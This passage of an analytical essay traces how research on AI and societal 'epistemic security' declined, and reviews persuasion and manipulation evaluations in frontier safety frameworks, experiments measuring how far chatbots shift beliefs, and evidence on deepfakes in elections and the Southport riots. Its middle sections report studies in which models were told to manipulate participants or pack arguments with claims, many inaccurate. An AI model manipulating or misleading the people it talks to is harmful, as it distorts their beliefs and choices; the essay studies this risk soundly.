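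Seger described a habit of thought that could have had the same effect. She had come to AI from bioethics, and said that working with people concerned about existential risk had taught her to question how likely each causal pathway was to end in disaster. If she were worried about AI and influence operations, she would start from the hypothesis that "it won't have an impact", then look for ways that might be wrong. This is good discipline, but the argument for epistemic security is hard to defend against it because so many of the argument's steps are unmeasured. Someone who applied the test honestly in 2022 might have concluded that the case was too weak to pursue, and later doubts about the size of the harm would have seemed to confirm that conclusion. However, nobody has documented a researcher leaving for this reason.

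Public indifference is a less likely cause. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 AI researchers and 396 registered American voters about 18 dangers from advanced AI. Respondents rated how likely each danger was within a decade or two and how much damage it might do. One danger was "knowledge deterioration", defined as "society's collective inability to determine what information is true or reliable". This closely resembles the "epistemic babble" scenario from the Cambridge workshops.

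Voters rated the 18 dangers, taken together, as more likely and more damaging than the researchers did. The gap for knowledge deterioration alone may have been larger or smaller. Both groups put accidents, the class to which Gruetzemacher and colleagues assigned knowledge deterioration, around the middle for likelihood and damage. They rated dangers such as extinction as less likely but more damaging. These ratings fit the explanation above, because researchers who rank dangers by their worst case would pass over those in the middle.

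Voters who expected a collapse of the information ecosystem to be very damaging tended to expect the same of economic dangers such as a financial meltdown. The researchers' answers showed no such link. Seger's imagined bank run suggests that the voters had some reason to connect the two.

In the survey, knowledge deterioration counted as an accident because the question's example was people blindly trusting a chatbot that makes things up. Information warfare appeared separately, as a geopolitical risk. These categories also never required respondents to consider the slow loss of trusted institutions without a faulty chatbot or a foreign enemy.

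The survey is weak evidence about the people who left the subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed about 8,000 people who had published at the leading machine learning conferences, and only 1.5 per cent finished the questionnaire. Most were probably engineers and scientists who had never worked on epistemic security. A single survey also can't show a change in opinion.

### A crowded field and a small team

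The government set misinformation aside at the Bletchley summit because, according to its own documents, other bodies already dealt with it. Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge, said that by contrast there had been no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier", according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit*. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, disagreed and pointed to several well-funded organisations that already worked on catastrophic risks.

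CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists China and Saudi Arabia among the participants. Their governments were more likely to agree with Britain about biological weapons than about what counts as false information. This may have influenced the summit's agenda, in addition to the official reasons, but that is only an inference.

The government was right that many people studied misinformation, which by 2023 had its own journals, conferences and fact-checking organisations. But these researchers and organisations focused mainly on false content and the platforms that carry it. The 2020 report was about whether a society can recognise a danger and act on it in time, which also depends on local radio stations, the reputation of drug companies and whether a ministry knows whom to call. The summit's organisers left misinformation to existing processes and did not assign this wider question to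 anyone.

The argument that a field already existed may have influenced researchers as well as officials. In 2022, a young scholar could help found the study of dangerous AI models, whereas misinformation research was already a large discipline. No account from the Cambridge group confirms that anyone reasoned this way.

The team's small size best explains the decline before ChatGPT, when neither rapid progress nor the summit could have had any effect. Seger completed her doctorate in 2022, and within about a year she was responsible for three subjects at GovAI. Avin had always worked on several kinds of risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of the 2020 authors, co-wrote a paper in 2023 on how to promote AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Such a project could lapse without anyone deciding to end it if a few people took other work and nobody replaced them.

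Funding may have encouraged this. AI:FAR had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, for research on the safety of increasingly general AI. The grant's effect on epistemic security research is not documented. The team's small size explains only why the work was fragile. Research on evaluating models also began with a few people, but it grew, so something else must have determined which subject attracted new researchers.

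### Political pressure

Research on false information became politically risky in the United States, but most of the damage came too late to explain the decline. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on the subject. Critics compared it to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August.

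The pressure reached universities in 2023. The Stanford Internet Observatory had tracked false claims about the 2020 election and Covid-19 vaccines, and had reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans in the House of Representatives, led by Jim Jordan, accused it of helping the government censor conservatives and subpoenaed the university. Activists also sued the researchers. In June 2024, news organisations reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down. The university denied dismantling it and said some work would continue, but several leading staff had left.

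The federal government withdrew from much of the field in 2025. In February the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. The same month, the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation and said it would no longer fund work to combat misinformation if that work could be used to restrict protected speech.

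Only the failure of the Disinformation Governance Board clearly came before 2023, and it happened in the United States, not Britain. The investigations of Stanford took place while Anderljung and colleagues were writing, so they could have discouraged someone, but their targets were American specialists in elections and vaccines. Showing that politics drove away researchers in Cambridge or Oxford would take evidence such as a rejected grant application or a statement from someone who avoided the subject out of fear. Without it, political pressure remains an inferred cause, and a weak one for the years before 2023. It is a much stronger explanation for why American researchers might not have taken up the subject afterwards.

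Britain had a milder version in 2025. The government had set up its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit to study and test advanced models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study how people could use AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and whether AI models might become dangerous themselves.

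It is unclear how much this changed. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description. Outside experts thought the government was turning from safety to national security, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

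Kyle's list of exclusions included bias and freedom of speech but not misinformation. But an institute that has to avoid arguments about speech will probably be cautious about judging what is true. The focus of its grants may have changed. Avin joined the institute in 2024 to lead a programme that covered deepfakes as well as cyberattacks, according to CSER. The first fund under the institute's new name was for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of AI systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The two programmes may simply have had different purposes, though.

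Some related research survived. In June 2026 the institute, now known as AISI, published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks, and filed it under "Human Influence". The test covers how a model treats one person at a time, so an official would learn little from it about whether a town could agree on the facts of an epidemic.

The motive for the renaming is also uncertain. Kyle's documented reasons were public expectations and the growing importance of AI to national security. Many people suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, because the American vice-president, JD Vance, had complained that same week at a summit in Paris about too much anxiety over AI safety, but this is an inference from the timing. The renaming was decided in 2025, so it can't have caused researchers to change subject in 2021 or 2023.

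### Whether the work moved elsewhere

Another view is that the research moved, rather than shrinking, to organisations concerned with defence and democracy, where a search of AI safety publications would miss it. Seger's career supports this view. According to the Tony Blair Institute, where she now works on AI policy, she co-founded a network at Demos that coordinates civil society groups' responses to AI-related information threats. She returned to epistemic security in several Demos reports, and OECD.AI still lists it among her favourite research subjects.

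Governments were also building their own capacity. France set up Viginum, an agency that detects foreign digital interference, in July 2021. Sweden opened its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 to identify and counter foreign attempts to mislead the population. Both began work well before the Bletchley summit, and the total number of people in Europe working on threats to public information probably rose during these years.

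But not all defence institutions moved in that direction. Dstl had helped with the Cambridge project, but when Kyle described its work with the AI Security Institute in 2025, he mentioned only assessing what AI could contribute to science with both peaceful and military uses. Dstl may well have had other projects on information that he had no reason to mention.

The rival view is right about influence operations, which fit a security agency's mission because foreign actors run them, but it is less convincing about the rest of the 2020 agenda. Viginum and the Swedish agency exist to counter foreign adversaries. They have no mandate to correct a health ministry that gives bad advice, and an agency like Sweden's would have had little to do in Kano, where a local doctor called for the boycott. It was also not their job to work out how poor public judgement might turn an epidemic into a global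 catastrophe, or to compare that danger with others. A few researchers, such as Seger, Clarke and Whittlestone, did that in essays and surveys between 2021 and 2023, but far fewer people worked on it than on models.

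## Persuasion as a property of models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who turned from studying societies to testing models kept part of the older concern, that software would become very good at changing people's minds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed persuasion and manipulation among nine dangerous capabilities, alongside cyberattacks and help with weapons. A model is capable of persuasion and manipulation, as the paper defines them, if it can shape people's beliefs, "even towards untrue beliefs", or get them to do things they would not otherwise do.

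Their definition of an extreme risk would have covered much of what worried the Cambridge group. It included disasters that kill tens of thousands of people, but also "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". The tests they proposed were narrower, dealing only with people who misuse a model and with models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. They knowingly left out structural risks, an idea that their co-author Dafoe had helped introduce in 2019, because a test of a model reveals less about harm that depends heavily on the model's surroundings.

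### How a test for manipulation works

An early test at Google DeepMind was a game called Make-me-say. Researchers give the model a word, and it has to get a human partner who doesn't know about the game to say it. If the word were "lighthouse", the model might start chatting about holidays on the coast. Scoring is easy because the partner either says the word or doesn't. But the partner has no reason to avoid saying "lighthouse", so the game shows little about whether a model could talk someone out of getting a vaccine.

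Google DeepMind's later tests are closer to real decisions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers first recorded participants' attitudes on a topic, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group did the task without AI, another talked to a model explicitly told to manipulate, and the third talked to a model without that instruction. The researchers then measured attitudes again and observed behaviour, for example in a simulated investment or a choice of dietary supplements, before debriefing the participants.

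*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates efficacy, which is how far a model changes what people believe or do, from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. A model can be high on one and low on the other. In the paper's studies, the models used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told them to. They were least effective on health, and success in one subject did not predict success in another. A single score could therefore mislead a regulator, because a model that seems harmless on supplements may still be good at persuading people to buy investments.

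King distinguishes manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices, from rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people act in their own interest. Many cases are clear, but some of the most important are not. For example, a model that told parents in Kano about the traces of hormones in the polio vaccine would have been stating a fact, but might still have led them to a choice that harmed their children.

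Persuasion studies with thousands of people are slow and expensive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests on people and a cheaper kind in which one model plays an influencer and another plays a voter. A laboratory can repeat the cheaper test for every new model. But it measures how easily one model can persuade another, so researchers have to check the results against human data before drawing conclusions about voters.

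### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. The company promised not to release a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

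The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities in April 2025. Under the new criteria, the company tracked a capability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counted as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criteria they failed. One was probably severity, because a corrupted election can be a serious harm without injuring anyone. Another was probably the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since people usually change their beliefs slowly and can sometimes change them back. Criteria like these would nearly always exclude damage to public judgement, however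 large.

The company also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". Seger and colleagues had based their 2020 report on much the same view. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It was also supporting technical standards and state laws to show where media came from. These measures address misuse of OpenAI's own products and forged media, but they would do little about societal problems such as the loss of local newspapers.

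Some critics objected to the removal, according to Fortune (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion needs a response from society, but did not accept that this let OpenAI "off the hook". He noted that output from OpenAI's own model o3 had called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to bring persuasion back at least as a research category. OpenAI had just created such categories for dangers it could not yet measure rigorously, but chose not to include persuasion among them.

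Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) then included manipulation among the four main risk areas.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the category. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets an alert threshold to warn it before a model reaches that level. When a model crosses the threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan, which may only be to move the threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. Before the company releases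 a model that has reached the critical level, it needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level "exploratory". It also argues against costly measures to prevent the theft of a model that reaches it, because manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. Epistemic security research examines whether those defences work. The company may be right to rely on them, but its model tests provide no evidence either way.

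### The European code

The European Union has gone further than either company by making manipulation a regulator's responsibility. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always consider: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are large numbers of people or the few who make high-stakes decisions. Including decision-makers is sensible, since some dangers depend mainly on officials' judgement.

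Developers who sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may use another kind of criterion if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks the code names. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model, or withdraw it if it is already on sale. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

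The code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's official documents. In May 2026 the company listed it as a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian law. The framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring after release might suit this risk better than testing before release. This is hard to reconcile with the code's requirement for measurable tiers. However, the document is a public summary, and the full version, which the code entitles the EU's AI Office to see, may contain more.

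The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the code's mention of democratic processes but called the wording "too vague" to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. The criticism is fair because a developer could comply by testing whether a model wins arguments, without ever considering where voters get their news. The code does list the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment among the sources of risk, and it suggests surveys and interviews with the public as ways to gather evidence. But developers must define their tiers by what the model can do, so this wider evidence is secondary.

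### What the experiments found

In 2024, while companies were deciding whether to track persuasion, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence. A control group talked to the model about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. In these experiments, persuasion by a model, which companies test for as a danger, made people's beliefs more accurate.

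The largest of these experiments on political opinion came partly from the British government's AI Security Institute. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

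A typical conversation shifted people's views by about 9 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make propaganda effective by tailoring it to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much training compute added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Telling the model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective.

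When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, because another model that was told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors probably occurred because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

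This loss of accuracy may matter more for epistemic security than the change in opinion does. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model designed for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained fewer than six claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. Someone might change their mind about a tax and also pick up several mistaken beliefs about the economy, which a test that records only the change in opinion would miss.

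The study also raises a problem for rules aimed at the largest models. The researchers had a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one that a scoring system predicted would persuade best. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the small model took about a thirteenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The scoring system was a version of GPT-4o, so the method still needed a large model. But the small model's developer could not have discovered the danger by testing the model before release.

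Voters' views of candidates seem harder to move than their views of policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a model that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements. Here too the models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

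None of these experiments tests the danger that Beth Barnes described in 2021, an AI companion that influences someone over months of friendly contact. A nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar model is closer to one with a canvasser. The experiments also differ in how long their effects lasted. Costello's participants may have retained what they learned because the model answered their own reasons for a belief they cared about, whereas Hackenburg's heard arguments about issues many of them had probably never considered. But nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

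### From one conversation to a population

Experiments like these measure the effect on people who talk to the model. The effect on a country also depends on how many people talk to it and how much of the change lasts. Suppose that a conversation moves people by 10 points, that 5 per cent of voters have one, and that a third of the shift lasts until the election. The average shift across all voters is then 10 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.17 points.

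The table varies the three invented figures one at a time.

| Immediate shift | Share of voters who have the conversation | Share of the shift that lasts | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | one third | 0.17 points |
| 20 points | 5% | one third | 0.33 points |
| 10 points | 50% | one third | 1.67 points |
| 10 points | 5% | all | 0.50 points |

A model test can supply only the figure in the first column. In Hackenburg's final study, the newest and largest models differed by about 3 points in 10, but the share of voters who discuss an election with a chatbot could plausibly be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The same model could therefore have fifty times the effect in one country that it has in another. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they paid their participants, and that it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, dense argument about politics with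 a machine.

The simple multiplication leaves out several things. If rival campaigns use the same model, their effects partly cancel. If 60 per cent of the conversations favour one side and 40 per cent the other, the net change in the first row falls from 0.17 to about 0.03 points. Repeated conversations increase the shift. Suppose someone talks to the model every month, each conversation adds 10 points, and a third of the total shift survives to the next month. Over the months, the shift climbs towards 15 points just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. People who change their minds may also persuade their friends, which experiments on separate individuals would not record.

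A small average effect can still do harm, because a tenth of a point might decide a very close vote. It may also hide a large change in one community. If the 5 per cent of voters all belonged to a community that got its news from one chatbot, that community would move by more than 3 points while the national average hardly changed.

### Harm that a control group also suffers

Even perfect figures for exposure and persistence would leave out much of what the 2020 report was about. Experiments measure the effect of a conversation by comparing people who had it with people who didn't. Both groups live in the same society, so if AI has made everyone less willing to trust recordings or newspapers, the comparison won't show it.

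Persuasion tests can also miss the harm done by flooding people's limited attention. The junk messages that swamped a Russian protest hashtag in 2011 worked without persuading anybody. A model that wrote such messages would score close to zero on persuasion, but it might do as much damage as one that scored highly. The damage comes from the volume of text, which a test of single conversations doesn't measure.

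Dependence on one source is even harder to detect with these tests, because it can do harm without any attempt to persuade. Suppose a town relies on three independent news sources, each of which gets one important story in twenty wrong, and people believe whatever at least two of them report. The town will be misled about 0.7 per cent of the time. If everyone switches to a single AI assistant that is as accurate as each of the old sources, the figure rises to 5 per cent, because people have no other source to check it against. The assistant would still pass a test for manipulation, and a test for accuracy would show it to be no worse than each source it replaced.

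Researchers also can't ethically test some questions. King reports that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to study manipulation in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be more vulnerable. An experimenter can test whether a model changes someone's choice of vitamins, but shouldn't test whether it can turn a parent against a polio vaccine, so the tests are least informative about the beliefs that matter most in a crisis.

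### The case for a narrow measure

People who defend these tests can accept all of this and still prefer them. An index of a country's news environment may describe the problem better, but a bad score does not require anyone in particular to act, while a test result can. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that worrying results should lead a developer to delay or pause training, limit who can use a model, or not release it. The European code turns part of that idea into a commitment that a regulator can check. A measure that captures only a small part of the danger may do more good than a complete one if it is more likely to lead to action.

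Defenders can add that they never claimed more. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that evaluation was necessary but "not sufficient", that risks depend on how a model interacts with a complex world, and that people might put too much faith in the results. That last warning applies strongly to persuasion, because a minister who hears that a new model has passed its manipulation test could easily conclude that someone is already protecting the public's judgement.

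The defence is strong where a result leads to action, but for manipulation that link is still weak. Google DeepMind has a critical level but calls it exploratory, and its public framework contains no number of points or share of people that would count as reaching it. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation. Nobody has to act on a narrow measure that has no threshold, which is also the main fault of a broad measure, and the narrow one covers less.

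OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release deserves more credit than its critics gave it. A company that monitors how its model is used can see roughly how many people discuss an election or a vaccine with it, which laboratory tests don't measure. It can also catch an influence operation in progress. But monitoring doesn't cover a small model running on a propagandist's own computer, and outsiders can't see the results unless the company publishes them. If developers published both their persuasion scores and the number of people who discuss politics with their models, outsiders could at least estimate the first two columns of the table. They would still have to go back to the same people months later to find out how much of the change had lasted.

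## Evidence on whether AI has damaged shared beliefs, 2023 to 2026

Persuasion tests show how a model can influence the people who talk to it. Finding out whether a whole country's beliefs have become less reliable is harder. By 2026, enough people had used AI for long enough to compare the four themes of Seger and colleagues' 2020 report with events. The report described a world in which interfering with decisions was getting easier, judging sources was getting harder, attention was scarcer, and insular communities formed quickly.

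Either recommendation systems or text and image generators could have damaged shared beliefs, but recommendation systems spread years earlier. ChatGPT can't have caused a fall in trust that began in 2015, though recommendation systems or politics might have contributed to it.

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, distinguishes between an influence operation's effort (what the operators do), exposure (who sees it) and effect (what changes as a result). Most published figures measure effort or exposure.

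### Counting fakes in the 2024 elections

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute reported signs of AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. They then used published reports to count the cases that went viral during that summer's European campaigns, and confirmed 16 in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

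The Alan Turing Institute found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election result that year. Sam Stockwell gave Parliament two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*: AI produced little of the misleading content compared with politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. Stockwell later put AI's share of disinformation in the European elections at 4 to 5 per cent, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. The News Literacy Project, an American group, found generative AI in 6 per cent of about 1,000 false claims it catalogued from the US presidential election, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024).

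The Turing researchers found more viral cases in the United States than in Europe and tracked how three of the best-known fakes spread. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary of the work, reports that the ten accounts that did most to spread a fake video of Kamala Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning people, and none looked like a bot. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The ten accounts that spread it most included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation, because they had reported that it was fake.

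Counts like these depend on each group's method. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, found 14 AI cases in France alone by searching 482 news articles from the first half of 2024. The Turing Institute found 11 cases across France and the European elections combined, but it counted only viral cases over a shorter period. Neither method would find a fake that circulated in private messages and never reached a journalist.

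The finding of no evidence also doesn't rule out a small effect. Researchers would have reported the same thing if AI had moved every election result by half a point, because nobody could detect a change that small. In one survey, 48 per cent of American respondents said political deepfakes had influenced their choice, but people are poor judges of what caused their own votes.

The most drastic episode of 2024 was in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been in single figures in most polls, had won the first round in November. Intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign on TikTok, including about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. As far as anyone has shown, the campaign depended more on TikTok's recommendations than on forged content. It is unclear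 how many votes the campaign won, and the annulment gave Georgescu's supporters a new reason to distrust the state.

### The 2026 midterms

No comparable count exists for the elections of 2025. Most counts start from news coverage, and CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that coverage of electoral deepfakes had declined. Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) describes newer uses of AI, such as financial scams and attempts to lower turnout or plant false material where chatbots will find it. In October 2025, for example, a fake news bulletin released days before Ireland's presidential election showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she won with 63 per cent of the vote.

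Before the American midterms of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million. Its figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. The figures measure spending on the advertisements, not their effect on viewers, and much of the money presumably paid for airtime that campaigns would have bought anyway. But the increase does show that AI-made pictures had become an ordinary tool of American campaigns. Earlier writers on political deepfakes had worried more about foreign agents and anonymous hoaxers than about the campaigns themselves.

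Foreign operators were also active. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an October report from OpenAI that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. These stories may matter more than a crude video, because each gained credibility from a real editor's reputation. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the federal government was cooperating less with states and companies against foreign influence operations, even as AI made them easier to carry out.

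There is therefore good evidence for the 2020 theme of easier interference, in the sense that interference takes less effort. None of these figures measures how many people changed their vote or decided not to vote.

### Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport and killed three girls. Within hours, people online were calling him "Ali Al-Shakati", a Muslim asylum seeker. The attacker had been born in Cardiff, and the police confirmed the next day that the name was false. But the law protects the identity of suspects under 18 and restricts what anyone may publish before a trial, so the police could say little about who he was. That evening a crowd attacked the police and a mosque in Southport. Riots spread to other towns, and on 4 August rioters tried to burn down a hotel in Rotherham that housed asylum seekers.

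Recommendation systems helped spread the false name. ISD (2025), a research group that studies extremism, told Parliament that X had put the name in its "What's happening" panel. Almost nine hours after the police correction, ISD's analysts searched for "Southport" and still got the false name as a suggestion. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) concluded that online activity, including amplification by these systems, "played a key part in driving the unrest". That is plausible, but the evidence consists of examples. ISD said that researchers could not gather large-scale evidence because the platforms don't give them the data. Much of the organising also took place on Telegram, where recommendation matters less.

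Generative AI's role is less clear. Channel3Now, a website that looked like a news service, published the false name. A Turing Institute report found that the site's owner had set it up through a service that "markets itself as using AI to generate content", according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. In *Riot Starter*, Stockwell (2026) treats the site as the original publisher, but news reports traced the name to an earlier post on X. If the news reports are right, software didn't invent the rumour, but it may have made it more believable by making it look like journalism.

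People also used AI to make pictures of white men chasing caricatured Muslims, and songs that called on listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker. Tell MAMA's *How AI generated images fuel anti Muslim anti migrant sentiment online* reports that, in a study of 622 far-right posts, pictures of racist conspiracy theories were amplified about 30 per cent more than other content. The posts may have differed in other ways, such as how many followers the accounts had.

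Some writers assign AI a larger role. LSE's *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025) presents the images as the cause in its title, and Buarque (2025), in *The Weaponisation of AI*, writes that AI "played a key role". Buarque includes recommendation systems, so much of the disagreement is about how to define AI. The rumour that sent people to a mosque was a name and a religion in plain text, which anyone could have typed, so the riots would probably have happened without image generators. Without recommendation systems the rumour would have spread more slowly, though it is impossible to say whether that would have given the police enough time.

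A similar rumour in the same county did not lead to riots in May 2025, when a man drove a car into the crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. Stockwell reports that 40 per cent of the posts speculating that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from inauthentic accounts, apparently run for advertising revenue. Merseyside Police, who had also dealt with Southport, announced within hours that they had arrested a 53-year-old white British man. One comparison can't prove much, especially since nobody died at the parade and the suspect's description contradicted the rumour completely, whereas the Southport attacker was the son of immigrants from Rwanda. But AI tools had improved between the two events, so the difference in outcome is some evidence that the lack of official information after the Southport attack mattered more than the tools did.

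### Fake recordings and false denials

In 2018 the liar's dividend was a prediction. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* with five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, then a response from the politician. When the report was in text, falsely calling it misinformation won the politician more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic was largely ineffective when the report was on video. In neither case did the tactic lower people's general trust in the media.

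This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that video still had the authority Rini feared it would lose. But the researchers ran the experiments before convincing synthetic video was common, so the result could be out of date. Repeating the video experiment every year would be fairly cheap and would show whether video is losing that authority.

Politicians and their supporters have tried the tactic. In July 2024 some people claimed that President Biden's televised address about leaving the election was fake, and cited the colour of his skin as proof. The next month, Trump falsely said that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Harris at an airport. Thousands of people had been there, and many had taken their own pictures. This supports Habgood-Coote's suggestion that witnesses can check one another, though a recording of two people in a private room could not be checked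 this way.

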